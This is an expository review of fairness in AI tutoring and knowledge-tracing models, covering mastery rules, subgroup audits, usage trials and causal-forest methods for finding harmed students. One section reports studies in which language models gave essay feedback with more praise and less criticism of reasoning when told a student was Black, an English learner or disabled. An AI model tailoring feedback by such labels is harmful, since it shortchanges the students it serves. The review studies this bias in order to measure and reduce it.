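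Corbett and Anderson then adjusted the parameters for each student according to their error rate, which improved the predictions of test scores. But in later experiments with the adjusted model, weaker students still tended to score lower, even though the model predicted that nearly everyone had mastered the material. Doroudi and Brunskill think gradual learning could explain this. Forgetting is another possibility, since the standard model assumes that students never lose a skill.

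Khan Academy, the free online learning site, found something similar with a stricter rule that required ten right answers in a row. Students who needed many problems to reach ten were more likely to miss the next question than students who got their first ten right. A streak is apparently weaker evidence of knowledge when a student has struggled to produce it.

Neither finding shows that weaker students would have learned more with a different rule. Extra practice on one skill takes time, and a student who moves on early sees more topics. In an experiment by Prihar and others, a lower mastery threshold led to more learning overall. Overestimating a student's mastery is harmful when the skill matters for later work and nobody returns to it.

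### Equal predictions, unequal teaching

Developers usually judge these models by how well they predict students' answers. A natural fairness check is whether the predictions are equally good for every group. The common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

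*Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) used a simulation to show that a model can pass this check and still lead to very unequal teaching. The simulation had two groups of students with 20 skills to learn. Group 1 had a 0.1 chance of learning from each problem and often guessed correctly, while group 2 had a 0.3 chance and guessed correctly less often. The simulation compared one shared model with a correct model for each group.

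| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared model:** AUC | 0.672 | 0.673 |
| Skills learned | 28.7% | 74.7% |
| Problems completed | 61 | 64 |
| **Correct model for each group:** AUC | 0.739 | 0.671 |
| Skills learned | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| Problems completed | 308 | 105 |

The shared model used a 0.65 chance of students learning from each problem, so it ended practice after about three problems per skill. That was far too early for both groups, especially group 1. The AUC did not reveal this because it measures only whether the model ranks answers in the right order, which a model can do while overestimating every student.

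The correct models show the reverse. Their AUCs differed by 0.07 between the groups because Group 1's answers were easier to rank. An auditor might report that difference as bias, but both groups learned about 96% of the skills.

Tschiatschek and colleagues chose an extreme shared model as an illustration, one that a developer fitting a model to data in the usual way would be unlikely to get. The example proves that equal AUCs don't guarantee equal teaching, but it doesn't show how often teaching is unequal when AUCs are equal.

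They also tested a possible remedy, a model that starts with several possible learning rates and gives more weight to the ones that fit the student's answers. In a simulation with Doroudi and Brunskill's slow and fast learners and 20 skills, both groups learned about 97% of the skills, compared with 94.5% for slow learners and 99.7% for fast learners under the ordinary pooled model. The fast learners also needed 120 problems instead of 170. With just one skill to teach, there was too little evidence about each student and the gap remained. This suggests that a tutor is most likely to misjudge students when they are new to it. However, each simulated student learned every skill at the same rate, which real students may not do.

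### Knowledge tracing in American schools

Zambrano and colleagues provide the most reassuring evidence from real classrooms. They studied 5,856 students in one school district who used MATHia, the successor to Cognitive Tutor. The model's AUC was 0.782 overall, 0.790 for English learners and 0.780 for other students. For students with special needs, it was 0.788. No demographic group differed from the overall figure by more than 0.013. They concluded that schools could use such models fairly with diverse students at scale.

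That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The results show that the model ranked answers about equally well for every group. But if it had overestimated every English learner by the same amount, their AUC would not have changed, and the tutor would still have moved them on too early. MATHia may also be an unusually favourable case, because its developers have spent more than two decades adjusting the content to fit this kind of model.

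In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues looked at the size of the predictions as well as their order. They used MATHia data on 8,549 students over two school years and compared the weakest quarter of readers with everyone else.

| | Weak readers: actual | Weak readers: predicted | Other students: actual | Other students: predicted |
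|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 68.7% | 70.8% | 77.6% | 75.2% |
| 2022–23 | 67.3% | 67.9% | 74.8% | 73.3% |

The percentages are the share of students' first answers that were correct. In both years the model slightly overestimated weak readers' performance and underestimated that of the others, as Corbett and Anderson found and as expected from a pooled model. The average size of the errors was about the same in both groups, so a check that ignored their direction would have missed this pattern.

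The overestimate for weak readers was small, at 2.1 percentage points in the first year and 0.6 in the second. It would probably lead only a few students to stop practicing any one skill at a different point. The groups are approximate because the researchers had no reading scores for these students. They used a model that estimates reading ability from a student's first activity in MATHia, including the number of attempts and hints needed, so "weak readers" may include students who were new to the software or weak at mathematics.

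Differences on some individual skills were much larger. Predictions for weak readers were 26 percentage points lower than for other students on a skill involving exponents, but less than one point lower on one involving geometric transformations. The 26-point gap is not necessarily an error, since weak readers may actually know less about exponents. But if they miss exponent problems because they cannot follow the wording, the tutor will give them more practice on exponents when they need help with reading. Stinar and colleagues suggest tracking reading as a separate skill on such problems, which seems better than changing the mastery threshold.

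Fairness audits don't usually include weak readers. Stinar and colleagues note that an earlier review by Baker and Hawn did not find them among the groups known to be affected by bias in educational software. Baker and Hawn themselves warned that researchers don't fully know which groups to look for. *Fair Knowledge Tracing in Second Language Acquisition* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives another example. In data from the language app Duolingo, prediction quality differed more between web and phone users than between learners in developed and developing countries.

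### Newer models and poorer pupils

Neural networks can use far more of a student's history than the four-parameter model can. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested four such networks on 15.9 million answers from 118,971 students on Eedi, the British mathematics platform. All four predicted less well for pupils who qualified for free school meals or related funding, with an AUC 0.018 to 0.023 lower than for other pupils.

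The most accurate network had the largest gap between the two groups. It estimates how difficult each question is. When the researchers removed that feature, the network's overall AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766 and the gap shrank to about the same level as in the other networks. Dang and colleagues describe this as trading fairness for accuracy, and mention returning to an older model as one response to a failed audit.

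Removing the feature would probably be a mistake here, because it would make predictions worse for both groups. The feature raised the overall AUC by about 0.04 and widened the gap by about 0.005. As in gap widening, both groups almost certainly benefited, but predictions improved slightly less for poorer pupils.

The results also depended on choices the researchers made. They found almost no difference between boys and girls on Eedi, but in data from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, predictions were worse for women in three of the four networks after correction for multiple tests. The university recorded marks out of 100, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off for counting a mark as correct. They found a gender difference with a cut-off of 40 or 70, but not with 60. On Eedi, 71% of students had no record of family disadvantage, so the audit leaves out most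 of the platform's users.

Dang and colleagues say that they do not claim immediate harm to students. They measured predictions, and we can't tell from a lower AUC for poorer pupils whether a tutor would stop those pupils' practice too early, too late or at the right time.

### Hiding a gap from the model

A developer who finds a difference in prediction quality between groups may want to remove information about the group from the model. Dang and colleagues tried two standard techniques. One gives students' answers different weights during training, and the other penalizes the network if a student's group can be inferred from its internal state. Neither reduced this difference without ruining the model's accuracy. Stinar and colleagues also found that reweighting had almost no effect in MATHia.

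Forcing the model to make the same average prediction for poorer and better-off pupils can do harm. On Eedi, pupils who qualified for free school meals got 52.9% of questions right, compared with 60.0% for those who did not. A single average prediction for both groups would be about 58.5%, which overestimates the poorer pupils by 5.6 percentage points and underestimates the others by 1.5.

*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) explains that a model that no longer predicted a gap between groups of students would look fairer but lead to worse teaching for the group that is behind. A tutor that offers help when a student is likely to fail would offer that group less help. It would also give them problems that are too hard and stop their practice too early.

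They also derive the minimum cost in accuracy. When a model has to remove the average gap without using a student's group directly, its mean squared error must rise by at least

p₀p₁Δ² / R²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the data, Δ is the gap that the best model would predict, and R² measures how well a student's record reveals their group. The cost grows when R² is small. If the record barely reveals who is in which group, the model can close the average gap only by distorting predictions for many students in both groups. With the Eedi figures above, the minimum would be about 0.001 if the record identified the group perfectly, and 0.017 if R² were 0.05.

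In the researchers' own tests on a network trained with real student data, removing the gap from the predictions raised the squared error by 0.021 on average. They call this small as an aggregate measure, but the errors run in one direction for each group, so they would repeatedly affect the same students. In a simulated tutor, the choice of objective and the amount of help available mattered more than whether the researchers had erased the group information. Requiring a minimum level of knowledge for each group, like the floors described earlier, prevented the tutor from closing the gap by holding one group back.

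Another possible safeguard is a model that declines to make a prediction when it is unsure, so that the tutor can ask more questions or refer the decision to a teacher. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested this on Eedi with models that declined about 20% of the time. The rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender. It rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because the older students had harder questions. Declining protects students only if the model tends to be unsure when it is wrong. The pooled model in the earlier example gave a slow learner a 97% chance of knowing the skill when the actual chance was 84%, so it would not have declined to make a prediction.

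### Detecting boredom and carelessness

Some learning software also uses models, which researchers call detectors, to try to infer a student's state of mind from signals such as response times and requests for hints. A tutor that mistakes slow, careful work for boredom might interrupt a student who is concentrating. This could happen more often to students who behave differently from those in the training data.

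*Population validity for educational data mining models* (Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues, 2014) tested detectors of boredom, confusion, frustration and concentration on urban, suburban and rural students. The detectors were generally more accurate for new students from the population they were trained on than for students from another. They carried over better between urban and suburban students than to rural students. Training on all three populations together helped but didn't fully solve the problem.

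Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) found less reason to worry in a much larger study, which used a year of data from 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform. They grouped students by demographics and by platform use. Detectors trained on one group worked about as well on the others, and training a separate detector for each group gave only a small advantage.

The two findings could both be right, because they concern different software and different ways of dividing students. More recently, in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues found that detectors of the same four states, built for an adaptive mathematics system, performed differently across subgroups. A developer therefore can't assume a detector will work in a new kind of school, and rural schools are a sensible place to check first.

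Detectors are hard to check because someone has to establish what the student was really feeling or doing. Zambrano and colleagues tested a detector of careless mistakes in MATHia against estimates from Bayesian knowledge tracing, which counted a mistake as careless if the student probably knew the skill and answered the next two questions correctly. The detector reproduced these estimates about equally well for English learners (correlation 0.834) and other students (0.842). But if the estimates themselves were wrong for English learners, the detector would have copied the error.

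### Feedback that depends on who the student is

Language models bring a different risk, because they can respond to a description of the student as well as to the student's work. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, tested this with 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama) to comment on each essay as an English teacher. They then repeated the request with one added sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or a statement that the student had a learning disability. The essays stayed the same, so any systematic change in the feedback came from the description.

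Essays described as written by English learners received more comments on spelling, grammar and vocabulary, and fewer on evidence, reasoning and counterarguments. If the description mentioned a learning disability, the feedback used simpler language and more often included advice to write shorter, easier sentences. Feedback for students described as Black contained more praise and more references to personal experience than feedback for students described as White, and it contained less criticism of unclear writing or weak evidence.

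To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues identified the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each description. They calculated the share of words in the feedback that came from this list, excluding common words and words specific to the essay topic.

| Description of the student | Share of typical words with no description | Increase with the description |
|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9% | +3.8 points |
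| Learning disability | 3.3% | +3.3 points |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | +4.3 points |
| Below academic standards | 10.6% | +2.4 points |
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 points |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 points |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 points |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 points |

The share of typical words roughly doubled for students with a learning disability and nearly tripled for Black students, but rose much less for girls. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers picked these words for being more common in the feedback with each description. But the four models wrote 2,400 sets of comments for each description, so chance is unlikely to explain shifts this large.

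When the researchers gave the models only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, some of the same language appeared, but the effects were much smaller and less consistent. The risk is therefore greatest in products that pass a student's profile to the model. It is lower when a tutor knows only a first name, but some risk remains because language models can also infer something about students from their writing.

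The models are no longer the newest, and newer ones may behave differently. The results still apply to some products in use, since the University of Maryland's chatbot ran on GPT-4o. However, they concern written comments on essays. In a long tutoring conversation, the student's own answers might soon outweigh the description, or an early assumption might affect everything that follows.

No student read this feedback, so we can't know from this experiment whether anyone would have learned less. Some of the changes might even help, since treating students differently is sometimes good teaching. An English learner may benefit from more comments on grammar, and simpler language could make feedback easier to use for some students with a learning disability. Stinar and colleagues cite a study by Finkelstein and others in which Black third-graders learned more science from a computer program that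 used African-American Vernacular English than from one that used the English typical of educational software.

The loss of comments on argument and evidence is harder to defend. The essays had the same weaknesses whichever student description came with them, and a student who never hears that a claim lacks evidence has less chance to fix it. The student would get less useful comments than the same model gave when it knew less about the student, which is a comparative shortfall. It would also be an absolute harm if the student's teacher would have written better comments. Tan and colleagues point to earlier research in which teachers, especially White teachers, gave students from minority groups too much praise and too little criticism, so the model's feedback might be no worse than the feedback it replaces.

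A developer can act on this before there is evidence about learning. Removing race and gender from the model's instructions loses almost nothing, because neither shows what an essay needs. Disability and first language are harder to leave out, because the student may need an adjustment. Stating the adjustment, such as explaining grammatical terms in plain words while still commenting on the argument, would leave the model with less to assume than the label alone.

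## How much depends on how students use the tutor?

A tutor that correctly estimates what a student knows still teaches little if the student ignores it or clicks through its hints. Students vary widely in how much they use the same software and how they use it, so its effects can differ even among students with the same background and prior scores.

### The five percent problem

Developers of practice software often report results for students who reached a recommended amount of use, such as 30 minutes a week. Holt (2024), in *The 5 Percent Problem*, examined such studies of four American mathematics programs. Horn (2024), in *The solution for the ‘other 95 percent’ to learn math*, lists the gains as 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.20 SD for DreamBox, 0.22 SD for i-Ready and 0.14 SD for IXL. In each study, only about 5% of students used the program for the recommended amount of time.

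According to Holt, those students tend to come from richer families and already be doing well. Education Next's *The Practice Problem* describes a similar pattern on Zearn, another mathematics platform. Students who used it as intended were more often white or Asian and from high-income neighbourhoods, and less often considered at risk.

The result for regular users can differ greatly from the effect of offering the software to everyone. Suppose a district offers a program to 1,000 students, 50 of them reach the recommended use, and the developer compares those 50 students' scores with the scores of the other 950. The table shows three invented cases, in standard deviations (SD).

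| | True effect on the 50 | True effect on the 950 | Difference the developer reports | Average effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only regular users are affected | +0.26 | 0 | 0.26 | +0.013 |
| Half of the difference existed already | +0.13 | 0 | 0.26 | +0.007 |
| Other students lose a little | +0.26 | −0.03 | 0.29 | −0.016 |

In the last case, the program slightly harms 95% of students, which makes the developer's figure look better because the comparison students do worse.

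In the Goblins rollout in Arizona, the share of students who counted as regular users depended heavily on the threshold. Barshay reports that half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, but only 6% used the tutor for at least half an hour a week. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who did not. Greater motivation may explain some of this difference, but it could also understate the benefit if teachers used Goblins mostly with struggling students.

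Spoken conversation and teachers' control over which problems to assign may have helped Goblins reach English learners and students with disabilities, who often make little use of such software. But their use of Goblins doesn't show that they learned more. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, hopes to commission a randomized trial.

### Scheduled time without much use

Two trials suggest that setting aside time for the software may not be enough. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI platform for teaching literacy in two American districts. One district used it in an after-school programme with 174 students in grades 1 to 5, and the other used it during school with 181 students in grades 1 to 3. All the students were supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week. The researchers randomly assigned some students to work with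 a human tutor, who offered encouragement and technical help but did not teach reading.

Among students without a human tutor, 39% in the first district and 47% in the second never used the platform. Average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week, far below the 30 minutes that the developer says students need to benefit. In weeks when students logged on, they averaged 13 and 26 minutes, but they logged on in only four or five weeks of programmes that lasted between 14 and 31 weeks. Students who used the platform tended to have higher prior scores and were less likely to receive special education.

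Human tutors increased time on the platform by about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second. They did not detectably increase the share of students who ever logged on, so they seem mainly to have helped students who would have used the platform anyway. Reading scores did not improve.

Both groups had the platform, so these trials can't show whether it helped or harmed anyone. Lead author Carly Robinson told Chalkbeat's Erica Meltzer (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*) that students never used it nearly enough to find out. She added that teachers may have given students other work, which may have been good for the students.

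### Khanmigo in Tennessee

In a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's language-model tutor, students in supervised sessions practiced much more but did not converse much with the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, they randomly assigned one or two grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily mathematics sessions for students below grade level. The other grades kept their usual remedial sessions, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but did not supply answers.

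Students in the chosen grades practised for an average of about 30 minutes a week. The effect on their mathematics scores was 0.020 SD in the first year, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.084 SD in the second (interval 0.004 to 0.164). Many students left the remedial sessions as their scores improved. For a student who stayed for all of the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate an effect of 0.142 SD. This estimate is more credible than a developer's result for regular users because it starts from the randomized comparison of everyone assigned, but it would be too high if students who left kept some of the benefit.

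The researchers matched messages to practice records for 563 students in the second year. Nearly everyone (96%) wrote to Khanmigo at some point, but the median student did so on about one practice day in three, and in 17% of the sessions that included a mistake. A tenth of students messaged it in at least half of those sessions, and another tenth did so in fewer than 4%.

About 39% of students' messages to Khanmigo were bare answers to its questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13% were minimal replies, such as "idk", or requests for the answer, and 9% had nothing to do with the mathematics. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A tutor that asks short questions will get short replies, so the bare answers are not necessarily a bad sign. But students rarely started a discussion of something they didn't understand. In January 2026, Khan Academy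 made the chat window open automatically, which made no detectable difference to how often students used it.

The gains probably came mostly from practice. Per hour, they were similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Among students with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week scored higher, but the number of conversations made no difference once the researchers accounted for mastered skills. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how students would do if they regularly talked to the tutor.

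Oreopoulos and Low detected no difference in the effect by prior attainment, special education, race or family income, but their estimates are imprecise. The average effect was 0.040 SD per term, and it was 0.013 SD larger for each additional SD of starting score, with a standard error of 0.040. By that estimate, a student one SD below the trial's average gained about 0.03 SD per term, but at the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval, the same student would have lost about 0.05 SD. Nearly everyone in the trial had started below grade level, so the results can't show whether stronger students would gain or lose.

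### Giving students a reason to use help

Students who can move on after a mistake have little reason to ask for help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a mastery rule would give them a reason to. The 3-point gain mentioned earlier, from combining an AI tutor with repeated practice, comes from this experiment. In March 2026, nearly 7,000 students in Hamilton County spent a class period on NUMI, a mathematics platform built for the study.

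The researchers randomly assigned each student to have an AI tutor or not and, separately, to follow a mastery rule or not. The AI tutor could help with the first step of a problem. After a wrong answer, it led the student through the solution with questions, while students without the tutor saw a written solution. The mastery rule required three right answers in a row before a student could move on.

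A week later, 6,327 of the students took a short test without AI. It had two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic that only other students had practised. The table gives the average number of right answers out of two.

| Version | Practised topic | Other topic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.780 | 0.672 | 0.108 |
| Mastery rule only | 0.740 | 0.643 | 0.097 |
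| AI tutor only | 0.739 | 0.645 | 0.094 |
| Both | 0.784 | 0.661 | 0.123 |

The AI tutor had a better effect on scores with the mastery rule than without it, and for the practised topic this difference was statistically significant. But students with both the tutor and the rule scored almost exactly the same as students with neither. The reported 3-point gain compares the last row with the second, on one of the two practised questions, and is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). Some of it may make up for a small loss from the mastery rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an AI tutor's effect depends on the rules around it than that adding a tutor improves learning.

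The effects were much clearer during practice. Without AI, the mastery rule raised the share of students who got three right answers in a row from 30% to 58%, but students under the rule did no better a week later. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They also took about three minutes longer to reach their next right answer, which left less time for later exercises.

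Oreopoulos and colleagues also compared groups of students who followed the mastery rule. The next table shows the AI tutor's effect on the same practised question, in percentage points.

| Group | Effect of the AI tutor | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above-median mathematics score | +3.0 | −2.9 to 8.9 |
| Median score or below | +0.5 | −4.6 to 5.6 |
| English learners | +6.3 | −2.5 to 15.1 |
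| Students with disabilities | +0.4 | −7.8 to 8.6 |

The effect did not differ significantly between stronger and weaker students, or by language or disability. Each student answered one question after a single class period, so the data can't rule out a loss of several points for any of these groups.

Even in a randomized experiment, selecting students by what they did with the software can mislead. Among students who got three answers in a row right, the AI tutor had a statistically significant advantage of 4.7 points. But the tutor may have changed which students reached three in a row, so this comparison has the same weakness as a developer's result for regular users. Oreopoulos and colleagues therefore treat it as descriptive.

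### Gaming the system

Some students use a tutor a lot without trying to learn from it, which researchers call gaming the system. A student may click rapidly through the hints until the last one gives the answer, or keep submitting guesses until one is right. In *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues cite research that links gaming more closely to frustration than to general disengagement. Students who do it more tend to have lower test scores and are less likely to go to college.

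Software can detect gaming from its own records. Vanacore and colleagues divided each student's activity into 20-second clips and looked for 13 patterns, such as a run of similar wrong answers. They counted an answer given within five seconds as a guess, and took spending three seconds or less per hint as a sign that the student was searching for the solution.

They applied this to the trial of four algebra programmes described earlier, which included ASSISTments with immediate help and with help delayed until the end of each problem set. With immediate help, the final hint contained the full solution, and students could not move on until they entered the right answer. With delayed help, students could submit only one answer per problem, so they had little opportunity to game the system.

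This makes a fair comparison difficult, because nobody could observe which students in the delayed group would have gamed the immediate version. Vanacore and colleagues estimated each student's tendency to game, α, from the behaviour of students with immediate help and from facts recorded before the trial. They then predicted α for everyone else. In their model, the effect of delaying help for a student with a given tendency is

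τ(α) = β₁ + β₃α

where β₁ is the effect when α is zero and β₃ is the change in the effect for each unit of α. If β₁ is negative and β₃ is positive, delayed help is worse for students who rarely game and can be better for those who game a lot.

In the trial, students with a low tendency to game the system learned more with immediate help, while those with a high tendency may have learned more with delayed help. If so, frequent gamers given immediate help learned less than they would have with delayed help, even though immediate help appeared to do better on average. The finding is tentative, partly because nearly half of the trial's students never took the final test. Results also differed between the trial's two games. One helped students whatever their tendency to game the system, while the other had a negative effect on those most likely to do so.

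The group that may have lost out here is defined by behaviour rather than demographics. In the same trial, students' prior algebra scores made almost no difference to the effect of immediate help, so a check by prior attainment would probably have missed this group. But a developer can't find the effect just by comparing students who game the tutor with those who don't, because the tutor's design influences who games it.

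If most students benefit from immediate help, delaying hints for everyone would be a poor response, but a smaller change may be enough. Vanacore and colleagues describe an experiment by Murray and VanLehn in which students had to wait ten seconds for a hint and were advised to ask only when they needed one. Students asked for fewer hints and did about as well overall. Those with little prior knowledge may have done better, though that result was not quite statistically significant.

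### When no benefit becomes harm

A student who ignores a tutor offered in addition to lessons gains nothing but loses little. If the tutor replaces a lesson, the same student also misses the teaching. Suppose a year of using the tutor is worth 0.20 SD, the lessons it might replace are worth 0.10 SD, and 40% of students ignore it.

| How the school uses the tutor | Students who use it (60%) | Students who ignore it (40%) | Average |
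|---|---|---|---|
| In addition to lessons | +0.20 SD | 0 | +0.12 SD |
| Instead of lessons | +0.10 SD | −0.10 SD | +0.02 SD |

In the second row, the average effect is positive even though 40% of students suffer absolute harm. The usual estimate of the effect on users, which divides the average by the share of students who use the tutor, would hide this harm because it assumes that non-users are unaffected. Here it gives +0.03 SD, which also understates users' gain. The problem is smaller where most students use the tutor, as in Sierra Leone.

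Older studies of online courses, which were not AI tutors, show how much results depend on what students would otherwise get. The Hechinger Report describes a study of make-up algebra classes in Chicago, in which 31% of students passed online, compared with 53% in person, and the online students also did worse on an independent test. Education Next's *Online Schooling* reports an experiment with eighth-graders who were ready for algebra but attended schools that did not offer it. Those given the course online scored 0.4 SD higher in algebra than a control group that took general mathematics. The students in the two studies were very different, which may explain part of the contrast. But the Chicago course replaced a teacher of the same subject, while the eighth-graders could not otherwise have taken algebra.

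The Khanmigo sessions replaced other remedial work, so students who sat through them without practising could have learned less than they would have from that work, even though the average effect was positive. Oreopoulos and Low can't tell whether this happened, because they can't identify which students in the comparison grades would also have sat through the sessions without practising. A tutor may also displace other learning among students who don't use it. At Maryland, participation in course activities fell even though few students opened the chatbot.

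## Which measures reveal harm that an average hides?

Finding out whether a tutor harms some students requires a more detailed measure than the average effect. The simplest measures require only a randomized trial and a few facts about each student. Others require records of how students used the tutor, or assumptions that researchers can't test with the trial data.

### Named subgroups and the worst of them

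The most direct measure is the average effect in each subgroup that the evaluator names in advance. For a group g, it is

τ_g = (mean score in group g with the tutor) − (mean score in group g without it)

The group has to be defined by a characteristic students had before the trial. "Students who asked for many hints" won't work, because the control group had no hints to ask for, and students who ask for many are probably struggling.

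Subgroup effects are easy to explain and to act on. A school that finds a loss among English learners can return them to ordinary lessons. But subgroup effects cover only groups that someone thought to name and that the school records. Each one is also an average, so gains and losses within a group can cancel out.

The worst-group effect is the lowest of these estimates, min τ_g. It gives a developer one number to keep above a floor, but sampling error biases it downwards. Suppose a tutor's true effect is +0.10 SD in each of ten groups, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about −0.05 SD, even though every group gained. An evaluator can correct for the number of groups examined, or check the worst group again in new data.

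### The change in the gap

The change in the gap between two groups is the difference between their effects:

change in gap = τ_ahead − τ_behind

A positive figure means that the tutor widened the gap. The comparison with a control group matters because a gap can grow over a school year without a tutor.

This measure is less precise than either of the effects it combines. In the British trials of an AI science tutor described earlier, the gap between disadvantaged pupils and others widened by an estimated 0.07 SD. If the estimates for the two groups are independent, the 95% interval runs from about −0.29 to +0.43 SD, so the gap may have grown or shrunk.

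The gap between stronger and weaker students can also narrow because the tutor harms stronger students, as in the earlier example, and it doesn't change if the tutor harms both groups equally. Evaluators should therefore report the tutor's effect on each group along with the change in the gap.

### Effects across the score distribution

An evaluator can also compare the whole spread of scores with and without the tutor. The effect at a given point q of the distribution, such as the 10th percentile, is

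effect at q = (score at percentile q with the tutor) − (score at percentile q without it)

Comparing scores at each percentile with and without the tutor needs no information about students except their scores. It can show, for example, that the lowest scores rose while the highest stayed the same. But the student at the 10th percentile with the tutor may not be the one who would have been there without it. In this invented class of three, we can see each student's score both with and without the tutor, which no real trial allows.

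| Student | Without the tutor | With the tutor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 62 | +22 |
| Ben | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Cara | 60 | 42 | −18 |

Without the tutor, the scores in order are 40, 50 and 60. With it, they are 42, 52 and 62. Each score in the ordered list is 2 points higher, so the tutor seems to have helped everyone slightly, even though Cara's score fell 18 points, from 60 to 42. The differences between the two distributions match the effects on individual students only if the tutor leaves the students' ranking unchanged.

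A drop at some percentile of the score distribution is more informative. If every student did at least as well with the tutor as without it, no percentile could drop, so a real drop means that at least one student did worse. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derives a minimum for the share of students who did worse. Suppose 25% of students score below 40 with the tutor, but only 20% do without it. At least 5% of students must then have done worse with the tutor, although the scores don't show which ones.

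### Searching for groups that nobody named

Students who lose may share a combination of characteristics that no evaluator would think to list, such as slow reading and high prior scores. A causal forest, the kind of model behind the CK-12 results on personalized help, searches for such combinations. It estimates the conditional effect

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where Y(1) and Y(0) are a student's scores with and without the tutor, and X is everything recorded about the student beforehand.

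A guide by grf-labs, which maintains a widely used software package for causal forests, explains the procedure. The forest consists of many decision trees, each of which splits the students in two by one characteristic, using the split that makes the estimated effects differ most between the two groups, and then splits each group again. To predict the effect for one student, the forest gives the most weight to the students who most often land in the same final group as that student. It compares the scores of those who had the tutor with the scores of those who did not, after subtracting from each score what the student's characteristics predict.

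A tree that searches for large differences will find some that are only noise. The algorithm Schmucker and colleagues describe reduces this problem through sample splitting, which uses one part of the data to choose the groups and another to estimate the effects within them.

Even so, a causal forest's predictions will vary between students whether or not the true effects do. In *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, Athey and Wager (2019) applied one to data on 10,391 students in 76 schools. Other researchers had simulated the data from a real trial of a short exercise meant to change students' beliefs about intelligence. The predicted effects clearly varied, but once Athey and Wager allowed for students in the same school tending to have similar results, they found no significant evidence in either of two tests that the true effects varied.

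One of those tests was a calibration test, which checks the predictions against the scores of students whom the forest did not use to make them. It fits the equation

Y − Ŷ = b₁ τ̄ (W − p) + b₂ (τ̂(X) − τ̄)(W − p) + error

Y is the student's score, and Ŷ is the score predicted from the student's characteristics. W is 1 for students with the tutor and 0 for the others, and p is the share of students with the tutor. τ̂(X) is the tutor's predicted effect on the student, and τ̄ is the average of these predictions. According to R Documentation's *test_calibration*, a b₁ of 1 suggests the average prediction is right, and a b₂ of 1 suggests the predicted differences between students are right too. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), which used the test in an experiment on reminding students to renew their financial aid, adds that b₂ should be close to zero if the differences are spurious.

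The value of b₂ can change which students count as harmed. Suppose the average effect is +0.14 SD and the forest predicts −0.10 SD for one type of student. If b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0.4, the corrected prediction is 0.14 + 0.4 × (−0.24), or about +0.04 SD. The forest correctly predicted that these students would benefit less than average, but they probably still gained a little. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) includes an example in which a random forest's predictions also varied more than the effects they were meant to predict.

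### Testing whether predicted losers really lose

A positive b₂ shows that effects vary, not that anyone is worse off. For that, the evaluator has to estimate the actual effect among the predicted losers. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, developed a way to test such rankings. The evaluator ranks students by predicted effect and calculates, for each share u of the ranking,

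TOC(u) = (average effect among the first u of students) − (average effect among all students)

TOC stands for targeting operator characteristic. If the ranking is meaningless, this difference is zero for every u. The test combines the differences into a weighted average. Equal weights for every u emphasize the students at the very top of the ranking, while weights proportional to u give the two ends equal importance.

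The method was designed to find the people who benefit most, so an evaluator looking for harm should rank students from the lowest predicted effect to the highest. If the predictions are any good, the differences for the students ranked first will be negative. A negative difference means only that these students gained less than average. If the average effect is +0.14 SD and the difference for the first fifth of the ranking is −0.10 SD, those students still gained 0.04 SD on average. Their average effect is negative only if the difference is below −0.14 SD.

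A ranking of students by predicted effect should be tested on different students from those used to create it. In *Note on testing for heterogeneity with grf*, Coppock and Offer-Westort (2025) simulated experiments in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, fitted a causal forest, and compared the half of people with higher predicted effects with the half with lower ones. The comparison found a significant difference far too often, and the problem got worse as the sample grew. It went away only when they used entirely separate data and models to rank people and to estimate the effects. Athey and Wager, who had suggested the simpler comparison, had called it somewhat heuristic.

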